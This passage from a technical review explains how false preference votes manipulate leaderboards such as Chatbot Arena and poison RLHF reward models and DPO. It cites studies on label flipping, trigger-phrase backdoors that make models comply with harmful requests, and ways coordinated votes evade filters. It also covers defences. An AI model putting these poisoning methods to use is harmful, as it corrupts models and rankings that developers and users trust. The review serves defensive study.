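| 30 simulated candidates, elaborate search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Four budgets and five runs are too few to locate a tipping point, so the jump from 5 to about 15 places in the first dataset is not clear evidence of a threshold. The jump came when the number of reversed votes doubled, which should increase the effect anyway. Yao and colleagues warn against reading too much into the shape of the curve and prefer the term "regime-dependent sensitivity", meaning that the damage depends on the budget and the data. In some other tests, the effect was already close to its maximum when 0.5%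 or 1% of votes were reversed.

Reversing votes chosen at random worked as well as the elaborate search, which took about a second per run. The random method probably chose only from votes whose reversal would help the target, because random reversals across a dataset of 100 candidates should mostly affect other items and often push the target in the wrong direction. If so, the result shows that an attacker who knows which item to promote gains little from further optimisation, but it doesn't show that careless errors are this harmful.

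Even the largest of these shifts would lower tau by only 0.006 if the other candidates kept their order. Datar and colleagues needed far more votes because they measured damage to the whole list.

### Why the thresholds differ

The budgets differ partly because the attacks with the smallest ones could choose which votes to change. The hostile voters in Datar and colleagues' simulation had to vote on whichever pairs they received, so for any given item, most of their votes had no effect. The small budgets also counted reversed votes, and a Sybil operator who can only add votes would need about twice as many on an evenly matched pair.

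The distance between the true scores matters at least as much. In the earlier four-item example, neighbours were 0.5 points apart, and always-oppose accounts first changed the order at a Sybil share of 30.6%. That share falls to 19.4% if neighbours are 0.25 points apart and rises to 40.6% if they are 1 point apart. A single percentage therefore can't describe how robust the Bradley-Terry model is. Several strong items often have similar scores, so the top of a ranking may change at a share that leaves the rest intact.

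More votes per pair protect a ranking against some strategies but not others. In the 200-item simulation, each item had about 10,000 votes, so the random error in its win rate was around half a percentage point. With one vote per pair, the error would be about 5 points. When 30% of votes are flipped, the honest gaps shrink to 40% of their size, and an error that large could easily hide them. The tau of 0.93 against flipped votes therefore depended on having many votes per pair.

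Extra votes don't protect a ranking when the false ones push consistently in one direction. In another simulation, Datar and colleagues increased both the number of items and the number of votes per pair from 50 to 250 while the hostile voters followed a fixed order. Tau stayed at about 0.84 when 10% of the votes were hostile and 0.68 when 20% were. The attacker had to cast more votes to keep the same share, however. In the 200-item simulation, 10% of the votes was about 100,000. Casting that many would be expensive on a paid platform but much less so on an open website where software can vote.

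## Raising one item: evidence from public chatbot rankings

Most of the evidence on how votes can raise a single item comes from public chatbot rankings, especially Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names and adds the vote to a Bradley-Terry fit. Anyone can vote. The operators have also published large batches of past votes, so researchers can add false votes to a copy and see how far a chosen chatbot climbs.

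A high ranking is also valuable advertising, which gives companies a motive to cheat. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Arena sells AI developers evaluations based on its users' feedback.

### What carries over to reward learning

Effects that follow from the Bradley-Terry formula itself also occur in reward models. For example, a vote between two items can change the rank of a third. The numbers from chatbot rankings apply less well to reward models, because most answers in reward-model data have only one vote each. Visitors to Arena also write their own prompts, whereas paid annotators judge whatever the developer sends them.

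A chatbot ranking is harder to attack than a reward model in one respect. To cast false votes for a particular chatbot, an attacker must tell the anonymous chatbots apart, which researchers have shown they can do. Someone who wants a reward model to favour praise for a product doesn't need to identify the chatbots, because the praise is visible in the answers.

### Arena votes as training data

Votes from the site have also gone into reward models. One documented case is NVIDIA's generative reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano*. In *Celebrating Community Impact*, a post marking three million votes, LMArena told users that each vote had "shaped real-world AI performance and development".

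For each pair of answers, this model predicted which was better and by how much. Training penalised it according to how far its prediction was from the recorded preference, so a false vote in the data would have been treated as correct. During RLHF, the chatbot wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the trained reward model compared each answer with the next, and the last with the first. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, NVIDIA had the reward model compare every pair of answers instead.

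Nothing suggests that anyone manipulated the votes NVIDIA used. Its reward model scored only the text of the answers, so a campaign for one chatbot would probably have trained it to give higher scores to that chatbot's writing style.

Some developers use only the prompts from Arena data. *R-Align* (2026), for example, used an Arena dataset as a source of prompts for RLHF and got the rewards from a separately trained model. False votes in the Arena data can't affect this kind of training, but a skewed selection of prompts can.

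### About a thousand votes for the target

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated an attack on a copy of Chatbot Arena with 1.7 million past votes. The simulated attacker sent prompts and voted only when it thought one of the answers came from the target model. It was right 95% of the time. The team refitted the ranking after every 1,000 prompts.

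They concluded that roughly a thousand votes can change the ranking if the site has no protection against bots. The table shows some of their results. The last column is the number of fake votes divided by the number of votes the target already had.

| Move | False votes | Prompts sent | False votes relative to the target's existing votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | 3.5% |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | 0.7% |
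| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 6.6% |
| 3rd down to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 | 4.0% |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 15.6% |

Even the largest of these attacks used under 0.2% of the votes on the site. That percentage makes the ranking look more fragile than it is, because all the false votes were cast in one chatbot's matches. As a percentage of the votes that chatbot already had, the attacks were many times larger.

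The last row also helps explain why low-ranked chatbots were easier to move. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that moving them took, on average, about 30% as many false votes as moving high-ranked ones. But the chatbot in 129th place started with only 2,443 votes, and relative to the votes each chatbot already had, moving it took more false votes than moving the fifth-place chatbot to the top. The site could therefore protect new and unpopular chatbots by collecting more honest votes on them.

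According to the paper's text, moving a high-ranked chatbot by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but the detailed results include two exceptions. Raising the fourth-placed chatbot to third took 1,236 votes, and lowering the third-placed one took 3,125. The third-placed chatbot was hard to lower or overtake because it had over 77,000 votes, more than any other near the top.

The attacker had to send about 65 prompts for every vote it cast, because the site paired 129 chatbots at random and a given one appeared in only 2 of every 129 matches. Casting 696 useful votes therefore takes about 45,000 matches, and a site can notice or limit that activity even if most of the matches end without a vote.

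### Voting on every match

Min and colleagues set out to use the matches that such an attacker wastes, which are those without the target chatbot. The live site had more than 190 chatbots by the time of their study, so any one of them appeared in about 1% of matches. A vote on two other chatbots can also help the target, because the fit links all the scores.

In every match, the simulated attacker voted for one side or the other, declared a tie, or abstained, depending on which would most improve the target's position. One version worked this out by refitting the scores to the full voting history. Another used only the scores on the public leaderboard and did almost as well, so withholding the vote data would give a site little protection as long as it publishes scores.

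The team used about 90% of the 1.7 million past votes as the history and tested six target chatbots, mostly from the middle and lower parts of the ranking. After 20,000 matches, attackers who tried to influence only the target's own matches had raised the target by an average of about four places, while those who voted strategically in every match had raised it by about ten. Voting on other chatbots raised the target by five or six places even when the simulation never showed it.

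Voting only in matches that include the target raises it more slowly per match but takes far fewer false votes. In a simulation with 129 chatbots, the target appeared in about 310 of 20,000 matches. An attacker who voted only in those matches raised the target about five places, while an attacker who voted in every match needed up to 20,000 votes to raise it ten. Which method is more practical depends on the site's rules. A limit on votes alone hardly affects an attacker who abstains most of the time, so the limit also has to cover matches that users view without voting.

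Voting in every match remained the better strategy when conditions were harder for the attacker. When the attacker couldn't identify the chatbots in half of the matches, its chosen chatbot still rose four to six places, compared with two when the attacker abstained from matches without that chatbot. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the gain by about one place. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) made the method more efficient by choosing votes according to their estimated effect on the gap at a chosen cut-off, such as the line between tenth and eleventh place. Moving a chatbot across the line took about 74 votes on average, compared with 92 for the earlier method.

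### Up to 20 places with 10,000 votes

Fleisig and colleagues tested all 55 chatbots in a dataset of just over 100,000 public votes. For each one, they added up to 10,000 strategic votes on random pairs, or about 9% of the enlarged total. The most successful attack raised a chatbot from 41st place to 21st. Every chatbot below second place could gain at least one place, and gains of two or three places typically required less than 2% of the votes.

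A simpler rule was to vote for the target whenever it appeared and otherwise for the weaker chatbot. Votes for the weaker chatbot create upsets, which shift scores the most, and so lower the scores of the strong chatbots above the target. The rule also raises the scores of weak chatbots, but this matters to the attacker only if one of them overtakes the target.

The best predictor of a large rise in rank was the number of chatbots just above the target. A chatbot below a tight cluster can pass many others with a small gain in score, while one below a wide gap may gain the same amount without rising. The number of places gained is therefore a poor guide to how much the votes distorted the score, and reward models depend on the score.

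Fleisig's and Huang's attacks needed broadly similar effort, measured by matches viewed, but their reported vote shares differ widely. Fleisig's attackers needed 2% of votes to raise a chatbot two or three places, while Huang's needed 0.04% to move the second-placed chatbot to the top. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Fleisig's attackers voted on every pair they saw, and only about 4% of those pairs included the target. Huang's attacker viewed 45,000 matches, equal to 2.6% of the site's past votes, but cast only 696 votes.

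Larger rankings are safer because the number of false votes needed for a given rise grows in proportion to the total number of votes. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, the same percentage of false votes produced about the same rise. The formula implies this, since multiplying all the vote counts by the same number leaves the scores unchanged. Arena's main text ranking now has more than five million votes, so if the pattern held, a 2% attack would take more than 100,000 false votes. Its coding and search rankings are closer in size to the study's dataset and would be easier targets.

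### Raising a chatbot without a false vote

Fleisig and colleagues also tested two manipulations that don't require dishonest votes. In one, an attacker chooses prompts that suit the target chatbot, such as questions in a language it handles unusually well, and then votes honestly. To simulate this, they found each chatbot's best language and added up to 10,000 copies of past matches in that language. One chatbot rose from 33rd to 18th place with Hungarian prompts, and another rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Some chatbots changed rank after as few as 500 additions.

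These gains may be partly an artefact of small samples. The team accepted any language with at least 20 matches, but 20 matches give only 40 appearances to share among 55 chatbots. A chatbot could look strong in a rare language after one or two lucky wins, which the simulation then copied thousands of times. Rises were indeed larger for chatbots whose best language had fewer matches. A second test is more convincing because it sorted prompts by broad traits, such as whether they involved mathematics or creativity. It still produced rises of up to 14 places.

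The other manipulation adds near-copies of an existing chatbot to the ranking. Suppose the target usually beats chatbot C, while its closest rival often loses to C. Each copy of C gives the target more wins and the rival more defeats. In a simulation with up to ten copies, most targets whose rank changed rose by one to seven places, and one rose from 19th to fourth. The simulation assumed that the copies performed exactly like the original.

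Adding copies and then choosing prompts raised one chatbot by 45 places, more than twice the best result from false votes. A check for fake accounts or dishonest votes would not detect either manipulation. A site can reduce the effect of chosen prompts by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. It can also refuse to list many similar chatbots at once.

The site's own procedures can also affect the ranking. According to a study of more than two million comparison records, reported by the technology news outlet The Decoder, opaque processes gave large providers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta an advantage. The alleged causes included private tests before release and uneven numbers of matches. LMArena disputed the claims. Like chosen prompts and added copies, these advantages would not require dishonest votes.

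### Countermeasures and their limits

Huang, Nasr and colleagues told the operators about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already screened for bots, limited how fast users could act, looked for malicious users and discarded votes when an answer named the chatbot that wrote it. By early 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots.

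The team measured defences by how much they raise the price of an attack:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + preparation

Here N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the number each account may perform, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole account. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays only for preparation, which the team estimated at $440. If the site allowed 100 prompts per account, the 45,000 prompts that moved the second-placed chatbot to first would take 450 accounts. Rejecting previously used prompts would cost the attacker about $2.20 more per prompt, or roughly $99,000 for the same attack.

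Requiring logins raises the cost of each account, but only by the price of the email address or phone number needed to register it. It may also change who votes and what they ask, since some visitors value anonymity.

A site can also look for accounts that vote strangely. In a test designed by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, the site calculates how likely an ordinary user would be to cast an account's votes. It then simulates many ordinary accounts and flags the account if fewer than 1% of the simulated ones look as unusual. The test caught attackers who voted at random in matches without the target, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those matches. It would also flag about 1% of honest users.

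The site could publish a slightly altered ranking to catch the more careful attackers. Accounts that follow the altered ranking will vote differently from people who judge the answers. Larger alterations catch attackers sooner but make the leaderboard less accurate. The test also needs a fair number of votes from each account, so an operator can weaken it by spreading votes across many Sybil accounts.

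Min and colleagues tried filtering individual votes instead, which can be done regardless of how many accounts cast them. They discarded every vote against a chatbot if the existing scores implied that it had more than a 70% chance of winning. Attackers who voted on every match still raised their chatbot six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. Such a filter also discards honest votes against the favored chatbot, so a chatbot with an undeserved high score would tend to keep it.

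Another option is to treat chatbots as tied unless their scores clearly differ. In a public Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the leader by adding nine votes or reversing three. When they repeated their tests and required the two chatbots' 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of plausible scores) not to overlap after the attack, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. The protection is still modest, since swapping the chatbots in 22nd and 23rd place took 26 added votes under the stricter rule, compared with two under the ordinary one.

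None of the three main studies cast false votes on a live ranking. Min and colleagues informed the operators in September 2024 and simulated their votes to avoid contaminating the real results, though they checked that they could recognise some chatbots from answers on the live site. Fleisig and colleagues also decided against a live test for ethical reasons. The simulations therefore show how false votes that get through affect the fit, but not how many the site would have blocked.

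The operators said in a note in the 2025 study by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. They should have been able to spot a crude attack from a few busy accounts in their records. They could more easily have missed an attacker who used many accounts and voted in line with the public ranking whenever the target model was not in the comparison, since the detection test in the same study failed to catch that behaviour.

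## How false votes spread through a neural reward model

A false vote in a neural reward model shifts the scores of the texts being compared and of similar texts that nobody has judged, whereas in a chatbot ranking it can shift only the scores of the ranked chatbots. An attacker can therefore raise a target text's score by voting on texts that resemble it. Honest votes spread in the same way, but they protect the target only if they concern the same features.

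### A reward with two features

Suppose a reward model uses only two features of an answer: how detailed it is, and whether it names a certain brand of running shoe. Its score is

score = w₁ × detail + w₂ × brand

where "brand" is 1 if the answer names the brand and 0 if it doesn't. Developers fit the two weights with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

Annotators judge 1,000 pairs in which one answer is one unit more detailed than the other, and the more detailed answer wins 730 times. In another 40 pairs, the only difference is that one answer names the brand, and the votes split 20 to 20. The best-fitting weights are ln(730/270), or 0.99, for detail and 0 for the brand.

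Sybil accounts now add 20 votes for the answer that names the brand. Its record becomes 40 to 20, and the brand-mention weight rises to ln(2), or 0.69. Every answer that names the brand gains 0.69 points, whatever its subject. For example, if a new answer names the brand but is half a unit less detailed than its rival, its predicted chance of winning rises from 38% to 55%, although nobody has voted on either answer.

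The 20 false votes make up 1.9% of all votes but a third of those on pairs that test the brand, and only the second share affects the brand's weight. Another 1,000 honest votes on detail would halve their share of all votes without changing that weight. Testing the model on honest votes wouldn't reveal the attack. The model would still correctly predict 73% of the votes on detail and 50% of those on the brand, because honest annotators are evenly split on the brand.

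The earlier formula for the effect of reversing one vote in a score table needs only a small change. The push on the weights is now d, the list of feature differences between the new winner and the new loser:

Δw ≈ H⁻¹d, where H = Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ

The sum runs over all votes, each with its own d and predicted win rate p. A text's score changes by the sum of its features, each multiplied by the change in its weight. Features that honest votes seldom test are the easiest to corrupt. In the example, H's entry is 40 × 0.25 = 10 for the brand and 1,000 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 197 for detail. Before the attack, reversing one vote on the brand would therefore shift its weight by 0.1, but reversing one on detail would shift its weight by only 0.005.

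A real network has thousands of features, and most pairs differ in many of them, so one vote moves many weights. The network also learns its features from the votes during training. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to how far a false vote spreads. Researchers have to measure the effect by retraining the model on altered data.

### Reversing the votes nearest to a target

Wu and colleagues made the broadest set of such measurements. Their simulated attacker aims to raise or lower one target's score by reversing a limited number of labels in a finished dataset. To raise a target, the attacker tries to maximise the share of other outcomes that the target matches or beats. To make the task hard, the researchers chose the outcome with the lowest clean score as the target to raise and the one with the highest clean score as the target to lower.

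Researchers tested two families of attack. Gradient-based methods estimate how changing each label would alter the fitted model and therefore the target's score, then reverse the labels with the largest estimated effect. Ranking methods look for outcomes similar to the target. To raise the target's score, they reverse votes against those outcomes, and to lower it, they reverse votes in their favour. Similarity can be measured by closeness in the raw features, in a network's internal representation or in the clean scores.

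The table shows the best results for raising a single target in each of the four domains.

| Domain | Training data | Labels reversed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | About 30,000 pairs of answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Shopping recommendations | 4,500 pairs of Amazon reviews | 1% | 60–70% |
| Shopping recommendations | The same | 5% | 100% |
| Simulated robots | 1,250 pairs of movements for each of three robots | 10% | About 90% for one robot, just over 50% for the other two |
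| Atari games | Pairs of recorded plays from three games | 5% | Nearly 50% |

In the safety data, 0.3% is only about 90 labels. That was also enough to lower a target's score with 100% success, while the reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs barely fell. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's fairly small set of prompts and responses, which makes many of the compared answers identical or nearly so. A target therefore has many similar responses in the data, and reversing the votes on those responses changes the target's score too.

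This explanation fits the two-feature example. Although the 90 labels were a tiny part of the dataset, they may have been a large part of the votes on answers like the target. The 0.3% figure therefore describes one target in one repetitive dataset and isn't a general threshold for reward models.

This result also comes from a single training run, because training LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023, took so much computing. The other domains each had five runs. We can't tell from one run how much the result would vary with a different random start, although an effect this large is unlikely to be pure chance.

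The robot and game results have a different weakness. A simulator's score decided which movement or play won, so the clean labels contained no human error or disagreement. These labels may therefore have been harder to overturn than real votes, many of which are close to even. In one robot task, lowering a target was far easier than raising one and succeeded nearly 100% of the time at 1% of labels.

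Which family of attack worked better depended on the task. Gradient-based methods did best on the robots, the two families were about equal on the games, and ranking by similarity did clearly better on the recommendations when the reward model was a neural network. Wu and colleagues could run only similarity ranking on the language model, because the gradient calculation would have been too large. Its simplicity also concerns them, because an annotator could apply the idea without knowing anything about the reward model.

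A simpler, linear reward model was harder to attack than the neural network. On the shopping data, an attacker had to reverse 10% of labels to reach 100% success against the linear model, but only 5% against the network. The network was slightly more accurate on test pairs (92.3% versus 91.5%), but it fitted every training label. A model that flexible can probably learn the false votes along with the honest ones.

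### Why the usual filters miss these votes

Wu and colleagues also tried several existing defences. One discards pairs whose features are statistical outliers. Another trains a model, removes the votes with the highest loss and trains again. A third, called ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels and corrects for it during training, which limits the influence of any one label.

On the safety data, none of these defences made a significant difference, even though only 0.3% of the labels were false. ALIBI worked best in the other domains. It made the attack much less successful for two of the three robots. On the shopping data, with 10% of labels reversed, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for raising a target and to about 40% for lowering one.

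The two-feature example shows how removing high-loss votes can fail. After the attack, the model gives the brand a two-thirds chance of winning, so each false vote has a loss of 0.41. Honest votes against the brand have a loss of 1.10, and honest votes for the less detailed answer have a loss of 1.31. Under the study's rule, the developer would remove one and a half times as many votes as the attacker corrupted, or 30 votes. All 30 would be honest votes for less detailed answers, so every false vote would remain.

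Such a filter works against isolated errors because they contradict the model's predictions, but twenty coordinated votes change the model enough that its predictions agree with them, so the filter no longer detects them as errors.

### How few reversals are enough

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) chose which preference labels to reverse so that a language model would write longer answers, which take more computation to produce. The selected reversals lengthened answers more than random ones did. Random reversals also lowered the answers' safety scores, as judged by a clean reward model, whereas the selected ones slightly raised them. The attack is a practical case of corrupting a feature, since it targeted length, a property of any answer.

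A later paper, *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025), analyses how few labels a malicious annotator would have to reverse for developers to end up with the reward function the annotator wants. The analysis first assumes that the network's features are fixed and that training adjusts only the weights on those features.

Under this assumption, the rule that predicted wins match actual wins has a close counterpart. The votes affect the fitted weights only through one total per feature, which is the sum of the differences in that feature between winners and losers. In the example with detail and brand, 1,040 clean votes reduce to two totals. If an attacker reverses five votes in favour of detail and five against it, the total for detail stays the same and the ten reversals are wasted. Reversing a vote on a pair that differs by two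 units in a feature changes that feature's total as much as reversing two votes on pairs that differ by one.

Kusaka and colleagues use this to turn any planned attack into one that changes fewer labels but keeps the same totals. A standard optimisation method solves the problem exactly if the attacker can set each label's probability instead of choosing one label or the other. They also prove that a richer set of features can't reduce the number of changes needed, because the attacker then has more totals to match. The reduction is largest when there are many more votes than features. In simulations, it began to appear at about five votes per feature.

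To test this on real data, the team started with a version of the answer-lengthening attack that reversed 5% of labels. They then retrained whole language models, so the features were no longer fixed.

| Dataset and model | Fewer reversals | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase in answer length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 11% | 29% | 29% |
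| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 30% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20% | 163% | 127% |

The method reduced the number of reversals more on HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 pairs, than on the PKU data, which has about 74,000. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the number fell from about 8,000 to 5,600, but the attack was also weaker, increasing answer length by only half as much. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 pairs, the method didn't reduce the number of reversals because the models had more features than there were training votes.

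Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study attacks on training that uses a fixed set of votes collected in advance. They analyse direct preference optimization (DPO) and restrict the policy to a simple form with fixed features. Reversing a vote then changes the gradient, which determines how training updates the parameters, by a constant multiple of the difference between the two answers' features. This change is the same at every stage of training. A similar rule holds for reward models that are linear in their features.

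An attacker therefore has to find a set of reversals whose pushes add up to the required push. Finding the smallest set is computationally hard in general, but Yang and colleagues prove limits that hold for every method. One limit depends on how similar the pairs' feature differences are. If the differences are all at right angles, 100 reversals can produce at most 10 times the largest push from a single reversal. The limit rises to 33 times if the similarity between any two is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and to 100 times if the differences are identical. This is a mathematical reason why datasets full of near-copies are easy to attack.

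Their experiments are small and start from an attack known to exist. In one test with 50 real comparisons, they chose seven labels, worked out which policy would result from reversing them, and then checked whether their two algorithms could find the seven. Both did, and the resulting policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. This shows that the algorithms can recover a planted attack, but it is weak evidence about whether an attacker could reach an arbitrary goal. The attack also corrupts 14% of the data.

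The same property can help the developer, who can calculate the largest possible effect of each reversal before training. In a follow-up paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) discard or down-weight the pairs with the largest possible effects, which also loses some information from honest votes.

### From the reward model to the policy

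Wu and colleagues also trained policies on their corrupted reward models, using the safety data and a randomly chosen target response. The clean policy chose that response less than 1% of the time. Policies trained on corrupted reward models chose it 93% of the time with 1% of labels reversed, 93.5% with 3% and 99% with 5%. The attack was a little less effective against the policy than against the reward model, where reversing 0.3% of labels had been enough for complete success.

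Training can magnify a small error in the scores, because the ideal policy weights each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the two-feature example, naming the brand adds 0.69 points to an answer's score. Suppose the starting policy names it in 1% of answers, and those answers are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. The share rises to about 4% with β at 0.5 and to 91% with β at 0.1.

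The starting probability matters just as much. If the starting policy mentions the brand in one answer in a million, the second setting raises that share to 0.1%. In practice, the policy might never produce such an answer during training, so the reward model could not reward one.

This probably explains much of what Sanderson and colleagues found when they corrupted several stages of training. They tried to make a model comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase. They added corrupted examples to supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate sample answers, and reversed some preference labels on prompts with the trigger. They tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

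Corrupting only the sample answers, by altering 2% of the examples of refusals, made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but subsequent training on honest preferences reduced this to almost zero. Corrupting only the reward model's votes had almost no effect on the final policy, even with 5% of pairs reversed. Corrupting both made the larger models, but not the smallest, comply with many of the triggered requests. The corrupted sample answers presumably made harmful compliance likely enough for the corrupted reward model to reinforce it.

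DPO was easier to attack. Reversing 1.5% of preference pairs made the smallest model comply with 92.8% of triggered requests, without any corrupted sample answers. Reversing 1% of pairs and altering 0.5% of refusals raised this to 100%. Sanderson and colleagues describe both attacks as having a total budget of 1.5%, but the 0.5% is a share of only 4,500 refusals, or about 23 examples, while the other percentages are shares of the preference pairs. The result shows that the stages reinforce each other, but not how best to divide a fixed number of false examples between them.

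The near-zero effect of 5% false votes is compatible with the 93% success that Wu and colleagues achieved with 1%. Their attacker picked the votes closest to one target response, and they measured how often the policy chose it. Sanderson and colleagues picked pairs at random, and their attack succeeded only if the policy complied with new harmful requests. Their attack also depends on adding a trigger phrase to prompts. An annotator who only votes can't do this and could at most use a word that already occurs in some prompts.

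### When accounts cannot choose their pairs

Most of these attacks start from a finished dataset and reverse whichever labels help most. A Sybil account on an annotation platform votes only on the pairs it receives. Suppose a developer buys one vote on each of 30,000 pairs, the platform assigns the pairs at random, and an attack needs false votes on 90 particular pairs, or 0.3%. If Sybil accounts cast V votes in total, the expected number that fall on those 90 pairs is

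90 × V / 30,000

At a Sybil share of 10%, the accounts cast 3,000 votes, of which about nine are useful. This number would usually vary by chance between 3 and 15. The last column of the table shows how many equally useful pairs the dataset would need for the expected number of useful Sybil votes to reach 90.

| Sybil share | Votes cast by Sybil accounts | Expected votes on the 90 pairs | Useful pairs needed for 90 useful votes |
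|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 0.9 | 9,000 |
| 5% | 1,500 | 4.5 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 9 | 900 |
| 30% | 9,000 | 27 | 300 |

The larger shares are plausible when few annotators label the data. The dataset behind the safety experiment contains about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs from only 70 annotators, and Wu and colleagues point out that four malicious annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of it. With random assignment, those four would still receive only about five of the 90 pairs on average.

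False votes do less damage when pairs are assigned at random than when the attacker chooses them, even if the same number fall on answers like the target. An attacker who can choose may reverse nearly all the votes on such answers. With random assignment and a 10% Sybil share, honest annotators still cast about 90% of those votes, so if the dataset had 900 such pairs, 90 false votes would compete with 810 honest ones. At this share, Sybil accounts that always opposed the honest majority could overturn only preferences that honest annotators hold by less than about 56 to 44.

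The brand in the two-feature example is vulnerable because honest annotators are evenly split on it. If Sybil accounts replaced 10% of the votes on its 40 pairs, its expected record would be 22 wins and 18 losses, and its weight would be about 0.2, compared with 0.69 in the earlier attack. With β at 0.1, even this smaller weight would raise the share of answers naming the brand from 1% to about 7%.

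Wu and colleagues recommend collecting several votes on each pair, which helps further. If three randomly assigned annotators vote on each pair and the majority decides, fake accounts with a 10% share of the votes would control only 2.8% of pairs, or about 2.5 of the 90 useful pairs instead of nine.

The closest experimental evidence comes from the robot and game tasks, where Wu and colleagues let the attacker see and change only part of the dataset. Sybil accounts are in a similar position, since they know their own pairs and can pick the best of them. The attack's success fell fairly slowly as the accessible part shrank. But Wu and colleagues did not run this test on the safety data, which produced the most striking result.

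The minimum-cost methods lose more of their advantage. Kusaka and colleagues describe their attacker as an annotator, but their calculation uses the whole dataset and may require reversing the preference on any pair in it. Accounts with a 10% share would receive only about a tenth of the required pairs. The attacker could solve a similar problem for the pairs those accounts receive, but might not be able to produce the same reward function.

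Fake accounts can be hard to catch even when pairs are assigned at random. An operator who casts 3,000 votes, nine of them on pairs useful to the attack, can answer the other 2,991 honestly. The accounts would then look more reliable than many careless annotators.

### Attackers who write the prompts or supply the pairs

Some systems give the attacker more control over what people judge. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, describe an attack on reward models for image generators. In one version, the attacker contributes pairs of images and honest annotators vote on them. The attacker alters the better-looking image in each pair so that it still appears harmless, but the reward model's image encoder represents it much like a picture of a different concept. Votes for that image then teach the reward model to favour that concept. No annotator has cast a false vote,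 so checks on who is voting would miss the attack.

Duan and colleagues found that repeated training against the reward model strengthens a small initial bias. Once the policy starts producing more images with the hidden concept, the reward model scores them highly, and the next round of training makes them more common.

Ordinary chatbot users can also choose what they vote on, because they write the prompts. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated users who could only send prompts and vote answers up or down. These users wrote prompts that made the model sometimes state a chosen falsehood, then upvoted it. The developer trained the policy directly on the votes, without a separate reward model.

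After training on 2,000 examples, 10% of them malicious, a seven-billion-parameter model chose a false statement about an invented animal in multiple-choice questions 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%. The rate depended on how the users had written their prompts. In a test with fake financial news, mixing 100 malicious examples with 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%.

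Hillel and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of malicious examples and much less on their share of the data. They suggest that the malicious examples all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback concerns other things and so doesn't counteract them. Similarly, in the brand example, extra honest votes on detail left the brand's weight unchanged.

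The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, except for insecure code, which appeared in 60% of solutions. For invented facts and fake news, the model mostly returned to its original answers. In one larger test, the model produced the falsehood in only 16% of open-ended answers, even though half of the 10,000 training examples were malicious. The multiple-choice figures therefore overstate how often a user would read the false claim.

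Yang and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result that seems to conflict with this: an attacker who adds false pairs to a fixed dataset needs a number proportional to the dataset's size. The two results concern different goals. An attacker who wants to dictate the whole policy has to outweigh honest votes on everything they cover, so more honest data increases the number of false pairs needed. Changing one rarely tested feature requires outweighing only the votes that bear on it, so more honest data makes the attack harder only if some of the new pairs test that feature.

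## Estimating which annotators to trust

If a developer records which account cast each vote, the votes also provide evidence about the accounts. An account that often disagrees with everyone else on easy pairs is probably careless or hostile. The median filter described earlier removes such accounts before the fit. Other methods keep every account and weight its votes by an estimate of how closely they follow the common scores.

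### Fitting scores and reliability together

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced a model called Crowd-BT. It gives each annotator a quality η, the chance that they report the true preference and not its opposite:

P(annotator picks i over j) = η·pᵢⱼ + (1 − η)(1 − pᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the ordinary Bradley-Terry chance that i beats j. Jin and colleagues later used a reliability γ that multiplies the score gap:

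P(annotator picks i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

| Annotator | Crowd-BT quality η | Reliability γ | Chance of picking the better item when the gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the common scores | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Clicks at random | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
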